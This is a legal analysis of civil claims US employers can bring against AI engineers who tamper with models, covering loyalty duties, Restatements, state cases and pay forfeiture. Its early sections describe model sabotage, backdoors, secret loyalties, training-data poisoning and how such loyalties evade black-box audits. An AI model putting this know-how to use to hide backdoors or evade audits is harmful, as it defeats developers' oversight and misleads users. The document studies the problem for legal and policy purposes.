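# Employee loyalty, forfeiture of pay and employment contracts as remedies against AI engineers who tamper with models

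## Model tampering by engineers and the civil claims an employer has

Model tampering is the secret alteration of an artificial intelligence (AI) model by someone who works on it or has access to the material that goes into it. The alteration may make the model worse at its job, or make it serve someone other than the company that owns it and the people who use it. A company in the United States can sue an employee who tampers with a model, and nearly all the law it would rely on is older than AI. The company can claim that she breached her duty of loyalty or a contract she signed, or that she damaged its property or deceived it. How much it can win varies by state. New York has the strictest rule on pay, under which a disloyal employee can lose what she earned during the disloyalty even if the company lost nothing.

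A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet (pre-training). They then train it on a smaller set of chosen examples and ratings that teach it how to respond to users (post-training). Someone can change the weights indirectly by changing the data at either stage, or directly if they have write access to the file.

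### Sabotage, subversion, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divide tampering into two kinds. One, model sabotage, reduces a model's abilities or reliability. The model may reason less well, or use more computing power for the same answer. They rate sabotage as fairly easy to notice, because developers can test a model's abilities on standard benchmarks. A small loss of reliability in one narrow field would presumably be harder to notice than a general decline.

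Model subversion makes a model behave in ways that advance the tamperer's interests. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three forms, from least to most sophisticated. The first is a systematic political slant, which evaluators can find by putting many political questions to the model. The second is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a sign that it is working on a government's code. A backdoored model can pass ordinary testing if nobody happens to supply the trigger. The third is a secret loyalty, a term Banerjee and Aarne use only for a model that schemes for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. They judged that the models of the time lacked the intelligence and independence for this, but that later models might soon have both.

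Kwon and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a model is secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. Kwon and colleagues classify loyalties by how broad their activation conditions are, from a single trigger to a continuous watch for opportunities. They also classify them by how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do, from one fixed action to acting on its own judgment.

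On this wider definition, a backdoor that favours a particular person counts as a secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can train such loyalties into openly available models and get them past auditors who see only the model's answers. The wider definition also suits a lawsuit better, because the employer's complaint would be that its engineer made the model serve someone else and hid the fact, which has little to do with how cleverly the model schemes. Banerjee and Aarne note that the same technique may produce either a backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty, depending on how capable the model is. Two engineers could therefore commit the same disloyal act and cause very different amounts of harm.

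Kwon and colleagues use "principal" to mean whoever the model secretly serves. In the law of agency, the principal is the person or company for whom an agent works, which here is the employer. In the first sense, a subverted model's principal may therefore be the person the employer is suing.

The intention in Forethought's version also matters in court. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives the example of a lab employee who alters post-training data to make the model loyal to the employee, which is an intentional loyalty. Its example of an accidental one is a badly designed reward function (the scoring rule used in training) that leaves a model loyal to the chief executive. The two models might look alike, so a company that finds a strange loyalty in its model still has to show that an engineer put it there on purpose before it can call her disloyal.

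### Which acts need inside access

An outsider can do some of this, because pre-training data comes largely from public sources where anybody can publish text. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories in 2025, after which users could get around the safety restrictions of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. They also cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to give models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters a backdoor. But an outsider cannot be sure that her text will pass the developer's filters, or that it will have the intended effect if it does, and Banerjee and Aarne consider it unclear whether this route could produce a sophisticated secret loyalty.

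Most post-training data is private, so apart from some openings through public datasets and user feedback, an attacker needs to be inside the company or control an insider's account. An insider can also see how the filters work, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet post-training data less strictly than text from the open internet. Changing the weights directly or replacing a finished model with an altered copy also requires inside access. Banerjee and Aarne think crude changes to the weights are easy to spot because developers can compare copies of the model saved during training, but they worry more about replacement.

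Outsiders can therefore carry out every form of tampering, except possibly instilling a sophisticated secret loyalty, but an insider can tamper more precisely. The company also has an employer's claims only against the insider, because a stranger who poisons public text owes it no loyalty and has signed no employment contract with it.

### Why a junior engineer has that access

Banerjee and Aarne single out the tampering risk from executives, who can override security controls and explain away unusual access. They add that junior researchers and engineers pose risks of their own. These employees work directly with the training pipeline, the choice of data and the weights, and they attract less attention than executives do.

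Job advertisements offer some support for this. In OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training*, the duties include writing and debugging code "across our research stack" for models that reach millions of users. The job also includes building evaluations, the tests the company uses to tell whether a model has improved. OpenAI gives a similar coding duty to software engineers who support post-training research. In Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* (2026), the engineer takes base models through the complete post-training process to produce the versions of Claude that customers use. In Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Reward Models Training*, the engineer builds the systems that turn human feedback into a training signal. None of these jobs requires a seat on the board or authority over anyone else.

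But a job advertisement lists duties, not permissions. A company may require a second person to approve every dataset change or release, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend. That an engineer who works on post-training could tamper with a model alone is therefore an inference, and its strength depends on the company's controls.

The LessWrong essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* attributes most of the danger to company leaders and states rather than to junior engineers. It argues that one researcher would probably need a lot of help from AI systems to train a model to have a secret loyalty that survives later training. The essay counts about 25 high-priority people and bodies that a model might secretly serve. Including every technical insider raises the total to between 500 and 2,000, but the essay considers those additional people low-priority.

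That objection is persuasive for the most ambitious loyalties, the ones that could help somebody seize power. It is much weaker for sabotage or a simple backdoor, which Banerjee and Aarne regard as technically feasible already, and an engineer at such a company may already have the help from AI systems that the essay has in mind. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as "moderately likely", below attacks by states, and point out that the categories overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic, when it registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026, named insiders with access to its systems among the threats to its data and models. The concern there was mainly unauthorized access to information, a problem related to tampering but more familiar.

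### Civil claims and prosecutions

In a civil case, the company decides whether to sue, pays its own lawyers, and can settle confidentially. It can also report a crime and hand over its evidence, but a prosecutor decides whether to charge anyone.

The standard of proof is also lower in most civil claims than in a prosecution. The company has to show that its account is more likely true than not (a "preponderance of the evidence"), whereas a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. This difference could decide a tampering case, because the evidence will often be indirect, such as logs of who changed which files, the timing of the changes, and perhaps a payment from outside. A jury could conclude that the engineer probably tampered with the model on purpose and still have a reasonable doubt. For the same reason, an acquittal does not prevent the company from suing her and winning.

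A civil court can order the engineer to pay money, or to do or stop doing something. It cannot imprison her for the tampering, although it can jail her for defying a court order. A criminal court can imprison or fine her, and can also order restitution, which compensates the victim for some losses without a separate suit. The civil and criminal cases can run at the same time.

Criminal law may fit this conduct badly. Banerjee and Aarne say that the federal Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved. In other cases, they expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against computer intrusion, but they say that, to their knowledge, its application to employees who subvert a model through legitimate access is untested. The difficulty is that the company gave the engineer permission to open the files. Claims for disloyalty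 and breach of contract avoid this problem because they depend on what the engineer did with that access and for whose benefit. Banerjee and Aarne mention civil liability only in passing, alongside the remark that severe legal consequences provide some deterrence.

### The claims and the remedies

The company's first claim is that the engineer breached her duty of loyalty by acting against it in the work it was paying her to do. Its second is that she breached a contract by breaking a promise in her employment agreement, in a policy that the agreement makes binding, or in the terms of her shares.

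The remaining claims are torts, civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract. Fraud by concealment applies when an employee hides a fact she had a duty to reveal, and the employer relies on her silence and is harmed as a result. Conversion and trespass to chattels cover serious interference with another's property, but it is debatable how well these old actions fit model weights that never leave the company's computers. Technology companies often sue departing staff for theft of trade secrets, but that claim requires that the employee took, disclosed or misused secret information, and an engineer who only tampers may have done none of these.

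If the company wins, it has four main remedies. Forfeiture takes away pay that the engineer has earned or is still owed, even if the company proves no loss. Disgorgement makes her hand over what she gained from the wrong, such as a bribe. Compensatory damages cover the loss the company proves. An injunction orders her to do something, such as return a copy of the model, or not to do something, such as access the company's systems.

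These remedies can yield very different sums in a tampering case. Banerjee and Aarne list ideology, recruitment by a foreign service and personal grievance as the insider's motives, and they doubt that tampering pays well compared with ordinary cybercrime. An engineer with a grudge may have made no profit for a court to take. Her pay is a known sum, but the company's loss may be hard to quantify, especially when auditors fail to detect a model's secret loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors who test only a model's answers usually miss it.

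### An invented engineer

A hypothetical engineer makes the sums easier to follow. She is a rank-and-file employee in post-training, neither an officer nor a director, and takes no part in managing the company. Each year she stays in the job, a further portion of her shares vests and becomes hers. The example has two versions, which differ only in whether she works in New York or San Francisco.

| Fact | Detail |
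|---|---|
| Salary | $400,000 a year, in payments every two weeks of about $15,385 |
| Vesting shares | $1.2 million a year |
| Unvested shares at discovery | $2.4 million |
| First act of tampering | 1 March 2026 |
| End of the active work | Within three pay periods, by 11 April 2026 |
| Discovery by the company | 1 March 2027 |

Between April 2026 and the discovery she does her ordinary work and tells nobody.

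Her pay is high by most standards but realistic for the field. OpenAI advertises its post-training job at $295,000 to $555,000 plus shares, and Anthropic offers $350,000 to $500,000 in New York and San Francisco. Fortune (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, put OpenAI's average stock compensation at $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people. A few very large awards can raise this kind of average, so a junior engineer might well receive less than $1.2 million.

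The vesting schedule is ordinary too. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, most of Anthropic's restricted stock units (promises of shares at a later date) require four years of service. Her $2.4 million would be the last two years of such a grant. Anthropic's units also depended on the company's public offering, but to keep the arithmetic simple, hers depend only on service.

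Her salary was about $46,000 for the three pay periods in which she did the tampering and $400,000 for the year up to the discovery. The shares that vested in that year bring the year's total to $1.6 million.

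## The duty of loyalty an ordinary engineer owes

An engineer owes her employer loyalty even if she never signed a promise about model weights, because the law makes loyalty part of the job. American courts disagree about how far that duty goes for junior employees. Some treat every employee as a fiduciary, someone held to a stricter duty of loyalty because others place trust in them. Others reserve that status for senior or specially trusted staff and expect less of everyone else.

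An engineer who is a fiduciary generally has to tell her employer important facts without being asked, so her silence about an altered model can itself be a breach. She may also have to hand over whatever she gained.

Judges often begin with the Restatements, summaries of American common law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Courts don't have to follow them, but many do. Two of the Restatements cover the engineer, and they differ on her duty of loyalty.

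### The rules for agents

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines an agent as someone who agrees to act on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. DeMott, who was the Restatement's reporter, or lead drafter, explains in *Relationships of Trust and Confidence in the Workplace* (2015) that it treats every employee as an agent, even the many who never deal with anyone outside the firm. On this view, all the duties in the Restatement's eighth chapter apply to a post-training engineer.

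| Section | The agent's duty | How tampering might breach it |
|---|---|---|
| 8.01 | Act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job | Making the model worse, or training it to serve someone else |
| 8.02 | Take no material benefit from a third party through her position | Accepting money to install a backdoor |
| 8.03 | Do not deal with the principal as, or for, an adverse party | Getting the company to buy poisoned data from a vendor she secretly works for |
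| 8.04 | Do not compete with the principal or help its competitors | Weakening a model so that a rival's looks better |
| 8.05 | Do not use the principal's property or confidential information for her own or a third party's purposes | Using the training systems to make the model loyal to herself |
| 8.09 | Stay within her actual authority and obey lawful instructions | Altering a dataset in a way she knows the company does not want |
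| 8.11 | Make a reasonable effort to give the principal important information | Saying nothing while the company releases the altered model |

Section 8.03 is of limited use against tampering because it applies to a "transaction" between the agent and the principal, and an engineer who quietly edits a dataset has not entered into one. The broad duty in section 8.01 and the property rule in section 8.05 cover most tampering and do not require a transaction.

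Under section 8.09, an engineer who has permission to open the files may still lack authority to alter them, because an agent's actual authority depends on what she reasonably believes the principal wants her to do. Even if her login lets her overwrite the weights of a finished model, a court can infer little from that about whether she thought the company wanted a backdoor in it.

She could argue that the company consented to what she did. Under section 8.06, that defence requires the agent to have acted in good faith, disclosed all the important facts and dealt fairly with the principal. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of act that both sides could expect in the ordinary course of the job. A clause that lets engineers "experiment freely" with models would therefore not excuse a secret loyalty. DeMott adds that the agent has no defence even if the principal would have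 agreed if asked, or benefited from what the agent did.

The employer has more freedom to vary the duties in sections 8.09 and 8.11, which DeMott classes as duties of performance, and can do so by an ordinary agreement in advance. For example, a company might tell its engineers to report model changes only through a particular review system. An engineer who followed that rule would have a fair answer to a complaint that she should also have told her manager.

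Courts use judgment in applying these duties. DeMott cites *Seibold v. Camulos Partners*, a 2012 Delaware case about a hedge fund analyst who downloaded large amounts of his firm's work to compete with it. The judge found a breach but warned against reading the property rule in a "nonsensical, Stalinist way" that punishes harmless personal use of an office computer. An engineer who runs a small hobby project on a company server is probably safe, at least from a claim of disloyalty.

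### The narrower rule for employees

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Employment Law* reached a different answer. As DeMott describes the final 2015 text, section 8.01 provides that employees in "a position of trust and confidence" owe a fiduciary duty of loyalty in matters related to their work. Employees who come to have the employer's trade secrets owe a limited fiduciary duty concerning those secrets. Other employees may owe an implied contractual duty of loyalty, depending on the nature of their position.

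Under the same section, an employee breaches the duty by competing with the employer while employed, misappropriating its property or otherwise self-dealing through her position, or disclosing or using its trade secrets for a purpose adverse to its interests.

Subversion for personal gain fits this list reasonably well. An engineer who takes a bribe to install a backdoor, or who trains a model to favour her own investments, has used her position for self-dealing. Whether the list covers helping a rival is less clear than it should be, because it refers to "competing" but, unlike section 8.04 of the Agency Restatement, does not expressly mention assisting competitors.

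Sabotage out of spite doesn't fit the duty of loyalty well. The engineer hasn't competed with the company or gained anything, and the weights are still on its computers. The company's best argument is probably the rule on trade secrets. Its weights and training methods are presumably secret and valuable, and the engineer used them for a purpose adverse to the company. She would reply that the rule is about exploiting secret information, and that she only damaged the thing that stores it. It seems a court could accept either reading.

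If a judge treated the list as complete, an engineer who ruined a model in anger might, oddly, be less disloyal in law than one who used it to make a few thousand dollars. The company could still rely on the duties of obedience and care, because the comments to section 8.01 refer readers to the Agency Restatement for an employee's other obligations.

Silence also matters less under the employment rule. DeMott notes that an employee without a fiduciary duty has no duty to volunteer information to the employer unless an agreement says so. The company could therefore lose its claim for fraud by concealment, since a draft American Law Institute text that DeMott cites finds a duty to speak where a fiduciary or confidential relationship requires disclosure. An ordinary employee without such a relationship could admit that she hid the change but argue that she had no duty to reveal it.

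DeMott also finds a contradiction over whether the employer must have suffered a loss. One comment to section 8.01 limits relief for breach of the fiduciary duty to cases of "economic injury to the employer". Yet section 9.09 allows an employer to recover profits that an employee made from such a breach, without a similar limit. The contradiction would matter if a company found a backdoor before anybody used it, although the company could probably count the cost of investigating and retraining as an injury.

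### New York, California and Delaware

New York's courts define the duty of loyalty in terms that cover every employee. In *Western Electric v. Brenner* (1977), the state's highest court used wording from a 1936 decision to hold that an employee must be loyal, must act in good faith and may not do anything inconsistent with the agency or trust. This duty does not depend on whether the employee manages anyone, so if the hypothetical engineer worked in New York, she would find it hard to argue that she owed no loyalty.

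California has moved in the same direction, most recently in *Guild Mortgage v. CrossCountry Mortgage*. According to California Employment Law Report's *Poaching Employees, Customers, and Pipelines* (2026), a mortgage lender sued a competitor in a dispute over the lender's staff and customers. The trial judge dismissed the whole case, partly because, in the judge's view, the employees owed the lender no duty enforceable in tort. The Court of Appeal reversed, holding that "an employee, while employed, owes undivided loyalty to his employer". There had been no trial, so the lender still had to prove its allegations.

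The court relied in part on *Stokes v. Dole Nut Co.*, which on its own is weaker authority than its frequent citation suggests. Two supervisors at a nut-processing plant in Orland spent about two years planning their own almond plant. Dole fired them when it found out, and they sued. Sparks (1995) upheld the dismissal, writing that an employee breaches the duty of loyalty by taking action "inimical to the best interests of the employer", and that the breach may let the employer sue.

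But the question in *Stokes* was whether Dole had good cause to fire two supervisors. Nobody sought damages from a disloyal employee, so the sentence about suing was an aside. Sparks made clear that an employer may fire someone for conduct too mild to support a lawsuit. *Guild Mortgage* matters more to a company that wants money from a junior engineer, because the employer in that case was suing and the court expressly extended the duty beyond executives.

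*The Duty of Loyalty Awakens* (2016), by the law firm Orrick, advises that under California law an employee is generally an agent who owes the company loyalty, even if it did not hire her to represent it. The duty would therefore generally cover an engineer who works on training data and never meets a customer.

*Guild Mortgage* also cites section 2863 of the California Labor Code, which requires an employee with a similar business of her own to put the employer's business first. The section would cover an engineer who neglects or weakens her employer's model while building a competing one of her own, but it has little bearing on an engineer with no side business.

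A Delaware court took a middle course in *Triton Construction v. Eastern Shore Electrical*, a dispute between two electrical contractors. Potter Anderson's *Triton Constr. Co., Inc. v. E. Shore Elec. Servs., Inc* (2009) recounts that an estimator who prepared one contractor's bids took a part-time job helping a competitor prepare its bids. The judge found that he was not a key manager. He ran no division, made no financial decisions and did not shape policy, and he attended weekly meetings only because the company was small.

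The estimator nevertheless lost on the duty of loyalty. He was an agent because his bids committed his employer to do the work at the stated price. Being an agent did not automatically make him a fiduciary in Delaware, but his access to secret information such as labour rates and profit margins did, whether or not the information qualified as a trade secret. Justice Berger (2010) affirmed the decision for the state's supreme court in a short order in *Triton Construction Company, Inc. v. Eastern Shore Electrical Services, Inc*.

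A post-training engineer has access to information at least as sensitive as a contractor's profit margins, which under *Triton* puts her in a position of trust. Unlike the estimator in that case, however, she probably cannot commit her company to a contract. The estimator's duty was also mainly to keep information from a competitor, and an engineer who tampers with a model may disclose nothing. To apply *Triton* to her, a Delaware court would have to extend it, by what seems a modest step, and hold that an employee trusted with secret information must also not damage what that information concerns.

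Other states are just as divided. DeMott contrasts two decisions: a Massachusetts court exempted rank-and-file employees from the duty of loyalty unless special circumstances created a relationship of trust, while a Pennsylvania court held an employee to the duty because she was an agent. Bagchi (2024) reports in *Fiduciary Principles in Employment Law* that most states once treated all employees as fiduciaries, but only a minority still do. The majority reserve that status for senior employees in positions of trust and confidence and apply a lesser duty of loyalty to the rest.

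### Whether write access makes an engineer a fiduciary

In a state that follows the employment rule, the company would have to show that its engineer held a position of trust. The comments to section 8.01 describe employees who use substantial discretion without close supervision in "managerial, supervisory, professional, or similar highly skilled work". Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is certainly highly skilled work. An engineer who chooses the examples the model learns from and can change them without asking seems to meet the rest of the description.

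DeMott's examples support the company's side. Law firm associates usually manage nobody, yet courts have heard fiduciary claims against associates who sent potential clients elsewhere or began competing before they left. Clerks who only enter data or review documents learn clients' secrets, so their firm must be able to trust them. DeMott concludes that people well below the top of a company can hold positions of trust.

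Close supervision could weaken a company's argument that it depended on the engineer's honesty. A careful AI company requires a second person to approve changes to training data, and the engineer's lawyer would use that rule as evidence of close supervision. A company without such a rule would have a stronger argument. DeMott observes that the Restatement of Employment Law does not explain how to classify an employee who has wide discretion but is intensely monitored. Engineers at a well-run AI laboratory fit that description.

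Under what is arguably the better reading, the test is what the reviewer could actually catch. A colleague who approves 10,000 training examples has probably looked at only a few of them and relied on the engineer for the rest. If a harmful change could pass review because the reviewer trusted her, the review did not replace trust in her. A rule that nobody can release a model until a separate team has rebuilt it from its original data could replace that trust.

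The duty of loyalty is harder to apply to an engineer who never meant to be loyal, such as one who takes the job on behalf of a foreign intelligence service. DeMott describes *Council on American-Islamic Relations Action Network v. Gaubatz* (2014), in which a man worked as an unpaid intern so that he could secretly remove documents and record conversations. The federal judge treated his fiduciary status as depending on whether he "understood himself as bound". Under that test, an infiltrator could avoid a fiduciary's duties because he was insincere from the start.

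DeMott prefers the approach of *Burdett v. Miller* (1992), where an accountant persuaded a woman who had taken his course to invest in worthless tax shelters. The appeal court asked whether he had invited her trust and held himself out as trustworthy, and gave no weight to his private view of the relationship. This rule is better for model tampering because an infiltrator who interviews well and accepts access to the weights has invited the company's trust, whatever she privately intended.

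#### The scholars' disagreement

The two Restatements reflect a wider disagreement about what an employee is. DeMott sees problems with both positions. If every employee is a fiduciary, an employer sued for wrongful dismissal can counterclaim for disloyalty, which may discourage people with good claims from suing. If only trusted employees are fiduciaries, employers may write "trust and confidence" into everyone's contract, and it is uncertain whether that wording would bind a court. DeMott also doubts that it makes sense to examine each employee's circumstances when fiduciary status usually depends on category.

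Other critics argue that the Restatement of Employment Law makes the duty of loyalty too broad. They say employers have generally won loyalty cases only when an employee left to start a competing business, and that employers could use the broader duty to keep staff from joining rivals even without a contract that forbids it. An engineer who tampers with a model could make the same argument, because tampering does not resemble leaving for a competitor.

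The worry behind that criticism is about people who change jobs, and the law has good reason to leave them free to do so. It does not really apply to her, because nobody has a comparable interest in secretly altering an employer's model. A court could accept the criticism in full and still hold that an engineer who installs a backdoor while drawing a salary has been disloyal.

*Employment as Fiduciary Relationship* (Bodie 2017) goes further than either Restatement by arguing that employers are fiduciaries too. Bodie, who was an associate reporter for the Restatement of Employment Law, argues that an employer must not exploit its position, especially where employees have no voice in running the firm. Where they do have a voice, he thinks the law should balance the duties on each side. Courts do not currently treat employers as fiduciaries. If they did, an engineer might argue that the company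 betrayed her first, for instance by misleading her about its plans for the model. Even then, it is hard to see how the company's breach would entitle her to retaliate by secretly tampering with a product that outsiders use.

Hong Kong is a useful comparison because its courts separate loyalty from fiduciary duty more cleanly. *Do Senior Employees Owe Fiduciary Duties To Their Employer?* (Fewins, 2026) describes a case in which the "President" of a film company claimed about HK$1.7 million in long service payments. Her employers argued that she should have told them about the legal limits on such payments when she negotiated her terms. The High Court rejected that argument. It held that all employees owe good faith, but that seniority alone does not create a fiduciary duty, and that a court must identify the particular undertaking that does.

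By that reasoning, a president is not a fiduciary when she negotiates her own pay, but a junior engineer could be one for a single task, such as keeping the released copy of the model intact. An engineer who tampered with that copy would breach even the ordinary duty, which according to Fewins requires an employee not to act disloyally or dishonestly.

### An engineer paid by a rival

Suppose a competitor pays the engineer $200,000 to make the company's model worse at writing code. Under the Agency Restatement, she has taken a benefit through her position, helped a competitor and used the company's property for a third party's purposes. She has also breached her duty of loyalty under California's "inimical" test and New York's rule. Under the employment rule, the payment makes her conduct self-dealing even if a court decides that she was not personally competing.

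If a foreign government or an activist group paid her, the rule about competitors would not apply, but the others still would. The company might also sue whoever paid her. In *Guild Mortgage*, the defendant was the competitor, and according to California Employment Law Report, the court reversed the dismissal completely.

An employer is more likely to have trouble with proof than with the law. The engineer controls some of the records that would show what she did, and *Triton* shows how a court may respond if she destroys them. The estimator had installed a program that overwrote selected files, and he later claimed not to have his home computer or a storage drive on which he kept the competitor's work. The judge found that the loss was intentional or at least reckless, and inferred that the missing information would have hurt the estimator's case. A court could draw the same inference against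 an engineer who wipes her training logs when she expects a lawsuit.

### An engineer who makes the model loyal to herself

Now suppose that nobody pays the engineer to tamper with the model, but she adds examples to the post-training data so that it favours her interests whenever it can. The model otherwise works as well as before. This breaches section 8.05, because she has used company property for her own purposes. The model's good performance does not excuse her, since under the Agency Restatement an agent cannot defend disloyalty by showing that the principal benefited overall.

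Concealment is central to this case. DeMott quotes a Michigan federal court's explanation that a loyalty claim is "really the opposite of a misappropriation claim", because the employee withholds information from the employer instead of taking it. That description fits secret loyalties unusually well, because the company still has everything it had before but doesn't know that its model has been made to serve someone else's interests.

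The hypothetical engineer stops tampering in April 2026 and then does honest work for almost eleven months. If she has a duty to tell the company about the tampering, her disloyalty arguably continues through every release of the altered model during that time. If not, she could argue that her disloyalty ended in April. How much pay she could forfeit may depend on which view the court takes.

California's older cases give the engineer some support. In *Stokes*, Sparks discussed a 1966 decision of the state's supreme court, *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen*, which held that a company officer need not always disclose plans to compete, but is liable if the silence harms the corporation. The engineer can cite the general principle, but the exception seems to describe her exactly, because the company sells a compromised product only as long as she says nothing.

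### An engineer who follows a superior's secret order

Suppose instead that a vice-president tells the engineer to add a backdoor, says it is a confidential security feature, and asks her not to mention it to the evaluation team. Section 8.09 requires her to obey lawful instructions from the company and from people it designates. If she reasonably believed the company wanted the change, she had actual authority to make it and was probably not disloyal. The company's claim would then be against the vice-president.

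The answer depends on how believable the explanation was. Companies have legitimate secrets, including hidden tests and markers that help them recognise copies of a model, and a junior engineer may know only her part of a project. Her belief would be much less reasonable if she were told to use a colleague's account, to give false answers to the people who check the model for backdoors, or to make the model obey the vice-president.

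An engineer could not rely on a vice-president's approval as the company's consent if she knew that he was betraying the company. Section 8.06 requires good faith and disclosure to the principal, which is the company. Her duty is less clear when the order comes from the chief executive, since to her he speaks for the company for most purposes. The board may be the only body able to object, and a rank-and-file engineer has little contact with it.

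An engineer may also maintain a backdoor innocently at first and learn the truth later. The duty to pass on important information would then require her to tell someone, and continuing to maintain the backdoor would be hard to defend. If a court applied the employment rule and found that she held no position of trust, she might have no duty to come forward, but she would still have to stop maintaining it.

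### An engineer who cripples a model she thinks dangerous

The last engineer acts from conscience. She believes the company's next model could help people make biological weapons, fails to persuade her manager, and secretly corrupts the training data so that the model performs poorly. She takes no money and hopes for no advantage.

Her motive makes her more sympathetic, but she still breached her duty. Under section 8.01 she had to act for the company's benefit, and she deliberately damaged its product. The test in agency law is whether the principal actually consented with knowledge of the facts, so it is no defence to say that she was protecting the company from a disaster and that its directors would have thanked her had they understood the danger.

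Her position is somewhat better under the Restatement of Employment Law. She did not compete with the company or deal for herself, so it would have to rely on its trade-secret argument or on her implied contractual duty. Even if the loyalty claim failed, the company could probably still fire her for cause, because *Stokes* allows dismissal for conduct that falls short of a civil wrong and few employers could be expected to keep someone who had corrupted their training data.

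#### What she could have done openly

The law gives an employee with safety concerns some room to act. Section 8.09 requires obedience only to lawful instructions, so she may refuse an order to break the law without being disloyal. She may also resign, because an agent can end her authority by telling the principal she renounces it. If the company fires her for refusing to break the law or for reporting its violations, she may have a claim for retaliation or wrongful discharge in violation of public policy.

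Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in California state court in June 2026. Kim alleges that he pressed for safeguards on the Grok chatbot and that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected them. He says that Ba fired him in September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. The companies did not immediately comment, and Kim would have to prove his allegations.

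Nobody in that report accuses Kim of tampering with a model. He says he complained repeatedly to the company, which lets him present his dismissal as retaliation. He also held a leadership post, so he had better access to senior people than a junior engineer would.

Kim's complaint alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He presumably tied his safety concerns to lawbreaking because claims of this kind usually need that connection. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous but cannot point to any law that the company is breaking or about to break would have a weaker claim, even if she raised the matter openly.

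Whistleblowing can conflict with the duty of loyalty when it involves disclosing company documents. The Whistleblowers Blog's *ALI Proposes a Duty of Loyalty Threatening to Whistleblowers* objected that a draft of the Restatement of Employment Law would create a duty of loyalty for all employees for the first time. It also objected that the draft would let an employer sue in tort when someone disclosed its documents, even if no contract or policy forbade it. Confidentiality clauses in employment contracts raise a similar problem.

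None of this protects covert tampering. A report gives somebody the information they need to investigate or stop the model, whereas an engineer who corrupts the data hides information from everyone, including people who might have agreed with her. If she refuses an order, the company can still argue with her, give the work to someone else or reconsider. If she secretly sabotages the model, the company loses that choice, and the damaged model may create a new danger if it behaves unpredictably after release.

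Suppose the engineer reports her concerns in January, hears nothing, and corrupts the data in March. The company still could not lawfully punish her for the report if it was protected, and if she were dismissed, a court would have to decide whether the report or the tampering led to her dismissal. But the report would not excuse the tampering, and the company could still sue her for it.

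## Forfeiture of pay under New York's faithless-servant doctrine

New York's strict faithless-servant doctrine makes disloyal employees forfeit even their pay for honest work they did during the disloyalty. Employees forfeit less under the rules in California and some other jurisdictions.

The hypothetical engineer could lose anything from nothing to $1.6 million, depending largely on whether a court counts her months of silence as disloyalty.

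### How the rule developed

In *Murray v. Beard* (1886), a timber broker learned that a shipping company was about to build a pier and would need many piles. He visited dealers in New York and Brooklyn, and each promised him 25 cents a pile if he secured the sale. He didn't tell them that he had the same arrangement with their competitors, or that the shipping company would choose a supplier by competitive bidding. He then submitted his own bid. The dealer who won the contract refused to pay him, and New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, sided with the dealer.

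The court's first reason was that the broker had given nothing in return for the promised commission. Its second reason, which became the doctrine, was that an agent owes the principal the utmost good faith and loses any right to pay if he "acts adversely to his employer in any part of the transaction" or hides an interest that would naturally influence his conduct.

Fifty years later, Crane (1936), in *Lamdin v. Broadway Surface Advertising Corp.*, applied the rule to a salaried employee. Lamdin directed sales of streetcar advertising during the Depression. His employer had begun to accept credit notes from hotels and restaurants that were short of cash, and it sold the notes to brokers at a steep discount. Lamdin arranged for a subordinate to bring in more of this business in return for a commission from the brokers, and secretly took half of it, $5,282.86 in a little over a year.

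The company still owed him $8,750 of the $22,500 he had earned over eighteen months, according to McAvoy's opinion in the lower court. He sued for it and lost. Crane held that a disloyal employee must hand over his secret profits and forfeits his right to pay.

Lamdin pointed out that a company vice-president may have known about the arrangement. Crane gave this little weight, because the vice-president had no power to hire or set pay, and the president had personally given Lamdin his instructions. An engineer who says a manager knew about her backdoor would probably have to show that the manager had authority to approve it for the company.

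The sentence that employers now quote most comes from the New York Court of Appeals' decision in *Feiger v. Iral Jewelry, Ltd* (1977). Under it, an employee can forfeit pay even if his services benefited the employer or the employer "suffered no provable damage". The employee in that case won, however. He had planned a competing business and taken the first steps towards it, but the trial court found that he had never worked less for his employer or taken its secrets. An engineer who spends her evenings planning a start-up likewise keeps her pay if she does neither of those things.

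None of these three decisions required anyone to return money already received. A company that discovers tampering after a year will have paid nearly all of the engineer's salary by then, so it needs a rule that lets it recover what it has paid. The Second Circuit's *Phansalkar v. Andersen Weinroth & Co* (2003) cites two decisions that allow this. In 1941 the Court of Appeals let a principal recover commissions it had paid to an unfaithful agent, and in 1984 a lower appellate court let an employer recover an employee's pay for the period of disloyalty.

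#### Why the employer need not prove a loss

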